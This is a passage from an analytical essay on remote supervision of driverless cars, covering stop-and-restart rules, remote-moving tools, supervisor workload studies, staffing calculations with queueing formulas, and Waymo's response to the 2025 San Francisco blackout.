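An exception applies if the standing vehicle endangers the safety and flow of traffic. The operator must then remove it from the road without delay, and the incident is investigated afterwards from the stored data. This is right for a shuttle standing just beyond a blind bend. But almost any vehicle standing in a traffic lane interferes with the flow of traffic, so under a broad reading of the exception, vehicles would rarely be investigated before restarting. The ordinance does not say clearly whether an uninspected vehicle may drive off, but it calls the removal *Abtransport*, or hauling away, which suggests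 that it may not.

The procedure also applies to ordinary stops. A shuttle that can pass the broken-down van only by crossing a solid line must first enter a minimal-risk state. Taken literally, the procedure then requires the supervisor to investigate and write up the result as well as approve the maneuver. This adds a little work to each request, though the investigation can be very short because the cause is visible on the screen, and software could write most of the record.

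The rule would probably not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. It restricts a vehicle that has reached its minimal-risk state, but the Cruise car first stopped before reaching that state, then moved again to reach it. Lawmakers could close this gap by applying the duty to investigate whenever a vehicle stops after a collision, except on fast roads.

### Moving a vehicle that is stuck

If the vehicle still works, the supervisor can usually suggest a new path and let it drive itself away. If this fails, companies have a few other tools.

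Waymo has a prompt that makes a stopped car move forward at 2 mph. It is meant for the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, and only specially trained staff in the United States may use it. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training, so there is no evidence of how well it works beside fast traffic.

As a last resort, Tesla lets a person drive the car remotely at up to 10 mph, which gives them much more control. Tesla allows this so that a car in a bad position can move promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. The system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before accepting commands. These are good precautions, but they mean that a car with a weak signal or a serious fault may still need somebody to fetch it.

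The effect of delay depends heavily on the speed limit. If it takes 300 milliseconds in total to send a picture and return a command, a car at 2 mph moves about 27 centimetres in that time, and a car at 10 mph moves about 1.3 metres. Tesla has not published its delay. Waymo's fixed steering angles reduce the risk further, because the agent doesn't have to steer from a delayed picture. But Waymo's tool can't reverse a car out of a junction or take it round an obstacle, and Tesla's presumably can.

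Where these tools don't exist or don't work, people have to go to the vehicle. Waymo's event response team, for example, arranges towing. A recovery crew is slower than a remote command, but it can look under the car.

Even with a low speed limit, a supervisor still needs to check for people under the vehicle before moving it. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian at no more than 7.7 mph, which is below Tesla's limit, and she would not have been safe even at 2 mph. Neither Waymo's letter nor Tesla's describes such a check.

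## What the work demands of one supervisor

Cruise's remote staff were looking through the car's cameras about five seconds after it hit the pedestrian in San Francisco, too late to help her. Anyone who opens a video feed from an unfamiliar street must first work out what is going on, an understanding psychologists call situation awareness. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard model of it with three levels. At the broken-down van, a supervisor has to perceive the van and the solid line, understand that the van isn't going to move, and predict whether an oncoming car will get there first.

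### Starting from nothing

A driver builds up this picture continuously, but a remote supervisor often starts without it. *Autonom und unfallfrei* (Dix, Helmert and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of the technical supervisor's job by psychologists in Dresden, collects estimates of how long building it takes. Drivers taking back control from an automated car needed five to eight seconds to perceive the scene and more than 20 seconds to understand what other road users were doing. A 2004 study of remote operators found delays of 29 to more than 162 seconds, depending on the problem.

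These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from different tasks and the last ones are over twenty years old. But a car travelling at 30 km/h covers 1.35 km in 162 seconds, so a vehicle should normally stop while it waits for help with an unfamiliar scene.

Video also leaves out some of what a driver perceives. Dix and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's estimates of distance differed by up to 29% depending on whether they sat in a car or on a chair beside it. This is a good reason to let the car judge the gap in oncoming traffic. A supervisor may also not hear a siren.

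A supervisor who switches to another vehicle has to build a new understanding of the situation. Dix and colleagues cite a study of search-and-rescue robots in which operators spent 30% of their time gaining and maintaining situation awareness. While doing this for one vehicle, a supervisor has less attention for the others.

In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) respond to this by splitting the job. Their design, developed at the Technical University of Munich, has a fleet manager who watches for anything unusual across the fleet and a remote operator who helps one vehicle at a time. Wolf and colleagues accept that one person could do both jobs in a small fleet.

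### Quiet hours and the hardest cases

People watching for rare signals tend to miss more of them as the watch goes on. Dix and colleagues describe a theory that people's capacity for attention shrinks when demand is low, so someone who has been idle handles a sudden problem worse than someone who was already active. They fear that technical supervisors will have long quiet periods interrupted by times when several vehicles need help at once. Night shifts add to the problem, since research links shift work to more errors and lower alertness.

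A related difficulty, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, is that designers automate what they can and leave people the parts of a job that were too hard to automate. People also get less practice because the machine does everything else, yet they are expected to step in when it fails. Dix and colleagues apply this to German law, under which the limits of the driving system determine what the supervisor has to do.

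Motional's experience fits the first half of the argument. As its cars got better at handling stationary obstacles, new supervisors lost many of the simple cases they could have learned from.

The argument about practice is weaker for a supervisor who answers requests from a large fleet. That person may see more blocked lanes in a month than an ordinary driver sees in years. But even in a large fleet, pedestrians are trapped under cars too rarely to give supervisors regular practice, so they can learn to handle that only in training.

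### A system that is usually right

Supervisors may also come to trust the vehicle too much. Suppose 199 out of 200 of its proposals are safe, and a supervisor receives 100 proposals per shift. A supervisor who approves them all without looking will get through about six shifts in ten without a mistake. Careful colleagues will do little better and take longer.

A supervisor can learn from experience that checking hardly ever changes the answer, and become careless. The share of correct answers won't reveal this quickly, because it is high for careful and careless supervisors alike. A control room could instead mix recorded scenes into the normal work, including some in which the right answer is to refuse, and count how many bad proposals each supervisor catches. Supervisors should not be able to tell the recorded scenes from real requests.

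### Up to four vehicles at road works

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when several vehicles need help at the same time. The 23 participants had an average age of 24 and no experience of remote control. They used a single 27-inch monitor to guide simulated cars through motorway road works. Between one and four cars needed help at once, and participants had two minutes to get all of them through.

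Participants could choose a path that the car suggested, place waypoints for it to follow, or draw its route with the mouse. In every case the car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions. After each trial, participants rated the usability of the interface and completed the NASA Task Load Index, a common questionnaire about workload.

| Method | Fewest inputs needed per car | Workload (20-point scale) | Usability (out of 100) |
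|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a suggested path | 3 | 6.1 | 82 |
| Placing waypoints | 7 | 8.0 | 65 |
| Drawing the route | 10 | 9.7 | 58 |

Participants could zoom out, but at the normal zoom level, someone drawing routes for four cars would have to make at least 40 inputs in two minutes, or one every three seconds. Choosing suggested paths would take at least 12. As one would expect from these counts, participants missed more requests as the number of cars grew, and the increase was steepest when they drew the routes.

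Average workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. Cars also waited longer for attention. Colley and colleagues treat this waiting time as the most important measure of efficiency, because a neglected car stops in its lane and holds up traffic.

Extra requests in this experiment mainly caused delay, and the quality of the routes suffered less. The cars' total deviation from the middle of their lanes was about four times as large with four cars as with one, so the deviation per car hardly changed. On a second measure, which averages over the distance travelled, four cars did about 25% worse than one.

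Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be manageable, and they favour two because they report that satisfaction peaked there. But by their own figures, participants were less satisfied with two requests (0.47) than with one (−0.86), since lower scores on their scale are better.

The finding about the interface is more convincing. Choosing a suggested path scored best on workload, usability and waiting time, and participants clearly preferred it. However, the experiment assumed that at least one suggested path was suitable. It shows how much work good suggestions save, but it didn't test how often people would accept a bad one.

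### Forty seconds for a puddle

Schrank and colleagues, most of them at the German Aerospace Center, tested 34 people aged 23 to 31 who held the engineering or technician qualifications that German law requires of technical supervisors. Participants sat at a workplace with seven screens, which showed camera pictures, a map, the vehicle's technical state and its requests. They sent instructions using the lowest screen, a touchscreen.

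Each participant dealt with three routine problems. In the first, a shuttle had stopped because it couldn't interpret reflections in a puddle, and the participant had to clear the shuttle to continue. In the second, a parked vehicle blocked the lane, so the participant set waypoints through the oncoming lane. In the third, a road was closed, so the participant chose a new route from a list.

Participants first did only these tasks, then repeated them during a memory exercise that stood in for other work, such as a request from a second vehicle. They heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous digit or, in the harder version, the one before that.

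| Problem | Time to accept the request | Time to finish after accepting | Workload, task alone (1–21) | Workload with the harder exercise (1–21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | 7.1 seconds | 33.4 seconds | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Blocked lane | 7.6 seconds | 50.8 seconds | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Closed road | 6.4 seconds | 46.3 seconds | 6.6 | 10.6 |

Participants took about 40 seconds in all to clear the shuttle past the puddle and nearly a minute to get it round the parked vehicle. Waymo says its supervisors usually answer in seconds, but they are practised and often face a narrower question. The participants had a few minutes to explore the screens and one guided run through the tasks.

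The memory exercise did not significantly change how quickly people accepted a request. They took about seven seconds longer to finish the task with the harder version than with the easier one, but neither time differed significantly from the time taken without the exercise. Practice may explain the lack of a significant difference, because everyone had already completed the tasks without the exercise. A control room that measured only how fast staff accept requests would miss the extra load.

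Participants also reported lower situation awareness in the harder exercise, where their ratings fell from between 7.4 and 7.8 to about 6 on a scale from −5 to 13. Schrank and colleagues consider the lower level sufficient for routine work, but they expect harder or unfamiliar scenes to have a larger effect. They advise against giving supervisors many extra duties and suggest someone else could talk to passengers.

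These ratings record how well people thought they understood the scene. The supervisor in Austin who answered "No" about the school bus might also have given a high rating. The experiment counted errors only in the memory exercise, where participants got about 28 of 30 comparisons right in the harder version. The experiment did not score whether their decisions about the vehicle were safe.

### What a simulator leaves out

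Both experiments tested alert young people in short sessions. The road-works sessions lasted about 80 minutes and the German ones about two and a half hours, including instructions and questionnaires. In the German experiment, each request came after 25 seconds of driving, so participants knew they would soon have something to do. A seven-second response time under these conditions is weak evidence of how quickly a supervisor would respond after several uneventful hours on a night shift.

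The simulations were also simpler than real work. Colley and colleagues left out connection delays and used one fairly straight stretch of road. Schrank and colleagues used three familiar problems. Participants in both experiments knew that nobody could get hurt. Dix and colleagues worry that remote work itself can feel like a computer game and weaken a person's sense of responsibility, so real supervisors may feel some of the same detachment as people in a simulator.

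Detecting rare mistakes would take far more trials than the German experiment included. Its 34 participants handled 306 requests in total. If supervisors made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 requests, there would be about a three-in-four chance that none would occur in 306. At a company that handles thousands of requests a day, the same error rate would mean several dangerous mistakes daily.

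Researchers can't use some of their best measures of situation awareness on real roads. In one common laboratory method, they stop the scene and ask people what they noticed. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) rules this out on public roads and recommends eye tracking and observers' ratings instead. Eye tracking can show that a supervisor looked at a bus, but not that the supervisor understood its flashing lights.

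Fixed questions can also give hints, since asking where the cyclist was reveals that there was one. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by having ten people watch eight driving videos and describe in their own words what was happening and what might happen next. Control rooms could use the same method in training, with scenes from their own streets.

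The most useful experiment still missing would last a full shift, with hours of normal driving and a few errors that the vehicle does not report. Neither Colley and colleagues nor Schrank and colleagues ran such an experiment, although a simulator is the safest place for it.

### Watching or answering

Supervisors can watch vehicles continuously or check on a vehicle only when it sends a request for help. Wolf and colleagues prefer the second approach, which Waymo and Tesla already use.

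Someone who watches one vehicle continuously already knows the scene when a problem begins, and may also catch an unreported error such as the slipped camera. But alertness tends to fade when nothing happens, and problems are rare with a good driving system.

Watching several vehicles makes each one harder to follow. Colley and colleagues describe an earlier project, HAVOC, in which 15 people monitored ten automated lorries and had to help in five events. Participants complained that they lacked the information to control a lorry properly and were unsure when it could drive itself again. In the road-works experiment, people with several requests spent most of their time looking at the car they were helping, about 30% looking at a second car, and only a few per cent looking at the list of any others waiting.

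Answering requests gives supervisors a task and a specific question to think about. Whether this keeps them alert depends on how often requests come. A pool of staff serving a large fleet may be busy all day, whereas the only supervisor of five shuttles could wait hours for a request. Supervisors also come to each request without having followed the situation, which leads to the delays that Dix and colleagues describe.

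A more serious weakness of this design is that a supervisor sees an unreported error only by luck. The shuttle with the slipped camera might request help with a van, and the supervisor might notice that the picture is tilted. But supervisors have little reason to look for other problems if their company measures how quickly they finish each request.

Better alarms help only with problems that the system has detected. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a set of studies with drone operators, describes an early system that required operators to keep checking the aircraft's readings against a checklist during the mission. The researchers identified this as the main trap for operators' attention and tested a display with orange and red fault warnings. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compares visual alerts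 with vibrations from a wearable device. Vibration could reach a supervisor who is looking at another screen, but it would not alert them to an undetected problem like the slipped camera.

Help on request is the better basis for supervising a fleet, with short inspections added. A supervisor could watch each vehicle for one minute every hour, at random times, with a specific task such as checking how much room it gives cyclists. For ten vehicles, this would take ten minutes an hour. The inspections would not catch a sudden error, but they would have a fair chance of finding one that lasted all morning. They would also give supervisors something to do in quiet periods.

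The fleet manager in the Munich design could do these inspections, but Wolf and colleagues are unsure whether someone who oversees a whole fleet would understand a single vehicle's situation well enough even to order a stop. The inspector should therefore look at one vehicle at a time.

### Shifts and training

The companies' letters to Markey describe very different working days. Aurora supports its lorries around the clock with 12-hour day or night shifts. Staff work four days in a row and take three off, then work three and take four off, averaging 42 hours a week including breaks. They must leave their workstations during breaks. They also receive training on fatigue and can report being tired without punishment.

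At May Mobility, staff work during the day and take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus a lunch break. This leaves six hours and 55 minutes of active work. Tesla's shifts typically contain seven and a half hours in the seat, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. Waymo gives examples of nine-hour shifts, one of them from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Its staff can log out whenever they are tired, and the software reassigns their requests.

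Aurora's long shifts mean fewer handovers and more days off, and a lorry waiting for advice does not need a quick reaction. But people are probably worst at judging an unfamiliar scene in the eleventh hour of a night shift, and none of the experiments covers that hour. Aurora could use its session recordings to compare the quality of advice at the start and end of a shift. Until it publishes the results, May Mobility's schedule seems the safer model.

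Training also differs between companies. Motional's programme takes about 60 days and includes classroom teaching, practice on a closed course and supervised work. Waymo certifies its agents by type of request, and all of them retrain and recertify every six months. Their training includes simulations based on recordings of real events.

Certification by task suits this work because judging a path around a van and checking whether a cabin is clean are different skills. Regular retraining also addresses Bainbridge's concern that skills fade without practice. Six months between sessions may be too long for a tool that staff have used only in training, such as Waymo's prompt for moving a car slowly off a fast road.

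Waymo measures agents' correctness and handling time. If an agent makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certification until they have had more training. This protects the public from repeated errors, but it may also discourage agents from admitting a doubtful answer that nobody else has noticed. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report safety concerns, and Waymo would do well to give the same protection to agents who report their own mistakes.

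### The dispute over driving licences

Waymo's agents in the Philippines need a valid Philippine driving licence, but not an American one, which is one reason Markey wants federal standards for remote staff.

Some of the arguments for requiring a US licence come from the other companies' rules. Aurora says the requirement lets it check applicants' American driving records and reject people with serious offences. Tesla requires at least three years with a US licence and looks for people who know the local traffic laws. A supervisor who has driven in the country is also more likely to recognise an unusual sign or a police officer's gesture, and to know without thinking that traffic in both directions may have to stop for a school bus.

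Waymo replies that its agents never drive the cars. It continuously verifies the agents' Philippine licences, requires clean driving records and good English, tests for drugs and trains them in local road rules. Its American team handles complex emergencies.

Waymo is right that a US licence is weak evidence of skill at this job. A driving test mostly checks whether someone can control a car from the driver's seat, not whether they can understand a street from a few camera pictures. Local knowledge matters, but a company can test it directly. All agents, including those in the US, should have to pass a test on scenes with school buses before they answer questions about them.

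Staff abroad may even have an advantage, because they could cover the American night during their own day, while rested. When it is 9 p.m. in Arizona, where Waymo has a centre, it is noon the next day in the Philippines. Waymo does not say which shifts its Philippine staff work, so it may not be using this advantage.

There is little independent evidence to settle the dispute. *Research Needs in Teleoperation* (2025), published by BASt, Germany's federal road research institute, still treats the competence and fitness of remote staff as open research questions. Waymo already measures whether its agents' answers are correct, so it could publish the error rates of its American and Philippine agents on the same types of request, adjusted for time of day and agent experience. If the rates were similar, the case for requiring an American licence would rest mainly on background checks and legal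 accountability.

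## How many vehicles one supervisor can serve

People in the road-works experiment struggled when several cars needed them at once. Normally, though, vehicles rarely all need help at the same time, and a control room can share requests among a team. One person can therefore serve far more vehicles than they could help simultaneously. The number depends on how often each vehicle needs help, how long each request takes, and how long a vehicle can reasonably wait.

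### From requests to people

Suppose 30 driverless cars each send four requests an hour, and a supervisor spends 30 seconds on each request. (These figures are invented to keep the sums simple.) The cars then send 120 requests an hour, which take 60 minutes to handle. In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the offered load is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the handling time in hours. Here it is 1, which is enough to keep one supervisor busy for the whole hour.

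One person would still be too few, because requests don't arrive evenly. Three may come in the same minute and none in the next five. A supervisor can't use quiet minutes to answer requests that haven't arrived, so a backlog forms in the busy ones. The number of supervisors therefore has to exceed the offered load by some margin.

Call centres calculate that margin with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. For an offered load *A* and *N* supervisors on duty, it gives the probability *P* that a new request has to wait:

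$$P = \frac{\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{A^k}{k!} + \dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}$$

Each term in the sum is the weight for a given number of busy supervisors, from 0 to *N* − 1, so at least one is free. The other term, which is also the numerator, is the weight for all *N* being busy. *P* is therefore the share of the time when no supervisor is free to take a new request. With a load of 1 and three supervisors, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 and the other term is 0.25, so *P* is 0.25 divided by 2.75, or 9%.

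The average wait over all requests is *P* × *h* / (*N* − *A*), where *h* is the handling time. With three supervisors, the average is 1.4 seconds. A company will probably care more about the long waits. The share of requests that wait longer than *t* is *P* × *e*^(−(*N* − *A*)*t*/*h*). Just under 5% of requests would wait more than ten seconds with three supervisors, compared with 24% with two. A company that accepts 5% of requests waiting that long needs three supervisors for its 30 cars.

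### Why a large pool needs fewer people per car

The table keeps the same assumptions and gives the smallest team that holds the chance of waiting to 10% or less.

| Cars | Offered load | Supervisors needed | Share of time each is busy | Cars per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 3 | 33% | 10 |
| 300 | 10 | 16 | 63% | 19 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 115 | 87% | 26 |

The largest fleet needs well under half as many staff per car as the smallest, with the same cars and equally skilled staff. In a large fleet, a burst of requests from some cars tends to coincide with a lull from others. Random fluctuations grow roughly with the square root of the load, so a load 100 times larger needs only about ten times as many spare staff.

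This is a good argument against setting the same legal ratio for every fleet. A limit of 20 cars per supervisor would be needlessly strict for the fleet of 3,000 and much too loose for the fleet of 30.

Pooling staff helps less when they can't stand in for each other. Waymo certifies staff by type of request, which splits them into smaller pools. There are good safety reasons for this, but it requires more people.

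A large pool also runs much closer to its limit. Suppose bad weather raises the request rate by 20%. For the 30 cars, the load rises to 1.2, which three supervisors can handle easily, and the chance of waiting goes from 9% to 14%. For the 3,000 cars, the load rises to 120, which is more than 115 supervisors can handle, so the backlog grows by about 600 requests an hour until the weather improves.

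The formula also assumes that supervisors work equally well at any hour. Supervisors who are busy 87% of the time have little chance to take breaks, let alone inspect cars that haven't sent a request for help.

### What Waymo's staffing allows

Waymo reported in February 2026 that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles a week. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a break could clear 8,400 requests an hour. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour on average, so the agents could handle at most one request per 2.8 miles driven.

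This rate is an upper limit, and Waymo's cars may request help much less often. The queue would also keep growing if agents were busy every second. If nine in ten requests are to be answered without waiting, 70 agents could handle about 7,000 an hour, or one per 3.4 miles. The assumed handling time matters even more. The upper limit is one request per 1.4 miles if requests take 15 seconds, and one per 5.7 miles if they take a minute.

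Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 agents gives 43 vehicles each, which overstates the supervision ratio because cars charging at a depot need little help. If Waymo's cars average 15 mph in service, including stops (another assumption), driving 23,800 miles an hour takes about 1,600 cars, or 23 per agent. The actual number will be higher on a Friday evening and lower at four in the morning. The 70 agents also include the team that handles complicated events, so fewer than 70 people answer routine requests.

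### The number nobody publishes

The request rate would turn these ceilings into estimates, but all seven companies that Markey asked refused to disclose it. The report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey records the refusals but not the companies' reasons. Staffing depends on how many requests still reach a person and how long they take, which Waymo could publish, so its objection that a raw count would include requests its cars resolve by themselves matters little for staffing.

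Waymo has also treated related figures as business secrets. At a California hearing in January 2026, it said the number of times its cars had stalled during a power cut was confidential. A judge reprimanded the company for withholding the number as a trade secret, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Waymo released the number three weeks after the hearing, but reserved its claim that similar data in its quarterly reports is confidential.

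In March, Waymo's representatives declined to give San Francisco's legislators the ratio of remote operators to vehicles in operation, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The company had already published its worldwide figures.

Waymo has a commercial interest in keeping its request rate private, because a competitor could use it to estimate Waymo's labour costs and judge how good its software is. That interest justifies delaying publication or reporting the figures confidentially, but not withholding them from regulators. A regulator who approves a fleet without knowing its request rate can't tell whether the control room has enough staff.

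The best public figures come from Cruise, which no longer exists. In 2023, its cars in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles on average, and staff answered 98% of requests for assistance within three seconds. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) cites both figures from press reports. If Waymo's cars requested assistance every 2.5 miles and each request took 30 seconds, Waymo would need at least 79 agents, more than it has. At one request every five miles, about 40 agents would be busy at any moment. Waymo's staffing is therefore consistent with one request every five miles, the lower of Cruise's rates, but also with a far lower rate.

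Without request rates, researchers have often used disengagements, which are occasions when a test car's driving system gave up control. Companies must report these to California. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) used the rate from Cruise's 2018 report, one disengagement per 5,205 miles. Cruise's remote interventions in 2023 were at least 1,000 times as frequent. The two measures differ because a remote session may only confirm a path the car would have taken anyway, though it still occupies a person.

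Goodall's estimate for the whole United States has the same weakness. Goodall assumes that a car needs help once every 397 hours, which was Waymo's disengagement rate in 2018, and that each request takes five minutes. On those assumptions, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all American driving. Five minutes is more than enough for a routine request, but if cars need help as often as Cruise's did, requests will come far more often than once every 397 hours.

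### Supervising only the dangerous moments

Hickert and colleagues work around the lack of a known request rate by estimating from traffic data when a car might need supervision. They studied motorway merging, which is hard for automated cars because it can depend on gestures and on other drivers making room. Their simulation reconstructed traffic on the interstates of Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties for one ordinary Wednesday in August 2018. It covered 1,097 merge points, with automated cars making up a quarter, half or three quarters of the traffic.

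A supervisor attended a merge only if the automated car and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within five seconds. With a quarter of vehicles automated, Orange County needed 24 supervisors at the busiest moment and about seven on average. Giving each automated car its own supervisor for the whole motorway trip would have required 3,406 supervisors. Across all the scenarios, attending only risky merges cut the number of supervisors by more than 99%.

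A merging car can't stop and join a queue, so Hickert and colleagues use a different formula, known as Erlang B. It gives the share of merges that find every supervisor busy and go ahead unsupervised:

$$P_N = \frac{A^N/N!}{\sum_{k=0}^{N} A^k/k!}$$

For tasks like this, a staff shortage leaves vehicles unsupervised rather than waiting for supervision, so the study uses reliability targets of up to 99.9999%. One team covering all three counties needed fewer people to meet these targets than three separate teams did, and the difference grew as the target rose.

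In some versions of the Los Angeles County simulation, automated cars also helped by sharing their plans and changing lanes to make room. Tripling the share of these cooperative cars, from 25% to 75% of traffic, raised the peak number of supervisors only from 25 to 38. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021), an earlier theoretical paper, had predicted that cooperation would reduce the number of supervisors needed per car as automated cars became more common. The paper concludes that preventing the need for supervision does more good than adding supervisors.

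However, the study assumes implausibly fast supervisors. A person would have about five seconds to look at an unfamiliar motorway and take control, far less time than people need to understand a new traffic scene. The study also leaves out breaks and the time between tasks. Its figures are best used to estimate how many risky merges happen at once, not to plan staffing.

### Ratios in use

Chinese companies discuss the ratio more openly because investors want to know when robotaxis will make money. *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Pony.ai, one of the largest operators, went from 20 vehicles per remote safety officer to 30. The article lists this change and cheaper hardware among the main reasons Pony.ai's cars now break even individually in Shenzhen and Guangzhou.

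Assigning more vehicles to each supervisor saves more staff as the fleet grows. Pony.ai had more than 1,700 vehicles in May 2026 and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to Caixin Global's *China robotaxi firms expand fleets despite regulatory pause* (2026). With all 3,500 in service, Pony.ai would need 175 supervisors on duty at any one time if each served 20 vehicles, and 117 if each served 30.

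Pony.ai's figure of 30 vehicles per supervisor isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 43 or 23. Each figure depends on whether the company counts all its vehicles or only those on the road, and on whether each supervisor watches particular cars or belongs to a pool that answers requests from the whole fleet. A company can also reach 30 vehicles per supervisor because its cars request help less often or because it lets them wait longer for a response, and the ratio alone doesn't show which.

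Remote driving allows nothing like these numbers. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* is a useful comparison.

A 2023 simulation of remotely driven lorries found that avoiding delays took about six drivers for every ten lorries. Five were enough if the average wait for a driver could be as long as 20 minutes. A remote driver must stay with one lorry for as long as it is moving, so remote driving saves staff only while lorries stand still.

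### Requests that arrive together

Erlang's formulas assume that requests are independent, so one car's request for help doesn't make another's more likely. This is reasonable for broken-down vans but fails when requests are correlated. For example, a flood or a power cut might cause many machines to request help at the same time.

About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. In Goodall's comparison, if all of them were automated and an emergency left them all needing a remote driver, the 19,072 operators estimated for the entire country could serve about one in eight.

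Daw and colleagues studied how staffing needs change when requests arrive in batches. In the design they considered, a car approaching a difficult spot simulates several possible futures and sends each to a different person. The same mathematics applies when one event causes many cars to request help at once. They found that the number of staff needed grows more slowly than the number of batches, as it does with single requests, but in direct proportion to the size of each batch, so doubling the batch size doubles the staff needed.

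In a rough calculation with their formulas, a control room has an offered load of 100 and keeps a reserve of two standard deviations. If requests arrive singly, the standard deviation is 10 and the room needs 120 people. If the same number of requests arrive in groups of 50, the standard deviation is about 50 and the room needs around 200. Daw and colleagues offer this approximation only as a guide to intuition, but they also show that planners who treat batches as a higher rate of single requests will always hire too few people.

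### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait until somebody answers.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal, and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back.

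The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of these. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the filing counts stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once.

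The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to SFCTA. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from the March hearing. Waymo also attributed the hotline delays to the surge in requests from its cars, so the backlog slowed the phone line that people needed to get the cars moved.

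Waymo's staff let trips continue at first because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations. They had also relied on the power company's estimates of when the lights would come back, which proved too optimistic. Both reasons are understandable, but each extra car on the road could send more requests to a control room that was already behind.

### Seven minutes for the last car

The total workload that day was probably not the problem. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, that would have been 58 hours of work, and 70 agents have 770 working hours between noon and 11 p.m. But if all 7,000 requests had arrived within one hour, a peak that a daily average would not show, they would have occupied 58 of the 70 agents for that whole hour, leaving 12 for Waymo's vehicles in every other city.

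Suppose 1,000 cars ask 70 agents for help at once, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The agents clear 140 requests a minute, so the last car waits about seven minutes before an agent looks at its request. Around 720 cars wait more than two minutes for an answer, which is long enough to count as a stoppage in California's statistics.

Even this is optimistic, since it assumes all 70 agents are free. If other requests keep 56 of them busy, the remaining 14 need about 36 minutes to reach the end of the queue. A company that has cut its reserve to improve its everyday ratio will respond most slowly when many cars need help.

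In a blackout, the traffic lights at the next junction are usually out too. If every car had to request help again after a minute's drive, the 1,000 cars would eventually wait about six minutes for each minute of driving. Waymo's cars requested help only occasionally, so the actual delays were less severe, but the example shows why a queue of cars may not clear by itself.

The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Across the industry, Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when they exceed capacity, and he warns that these systems can make delays compound. He noticed some Waymo cars blocking others. Helping a car at the back of such a jam achieves nothing until somebody frees the one in front. *FleetAgent* (2026), a research project, tries to identify which vehicles in a fleet are likely to need an operator, using short data messages instead of video.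 A similar system could prioritize a car blocking an ambulance over one stopped on a side street.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals spike, so that staff can act earlier. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there receive that information and send fewer requests. The company told the March hearing that it had also set up a way to prioritise problems and trained more hotline staff. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

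Reducing the number of requests is the right approach. Waymo would need 500 agents to answer 1,000 simultaneous requests within a minute, at 30 seconds each, and most of those agents would have nothing to do on a normal day. Marking the region replaces hundreds of separate answers with one decision.

There are two drawbacks. If someone marks a region wrongly, the mistake affects every car in it, whereas the supervisor's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin let one car proceed. Waymo is also removing a human check, which it introduced in its early days "out of an abundance of caution", from junctions where traffic is most confused. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can manage, but Waymo hasn't published how often agents told a car not to go.

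The new alert is also rather specific. The next surge may come from flooded streets, a marathon or an evacuation. An alert for any unusual rise in requests from one area would cover those too.

This risk was foreseeable before the blackout. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal vehicle regulator, called it "not an edge case" in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), because California often loses power. In the same article, Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials.

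### A hundred stalled cars in Wuhan

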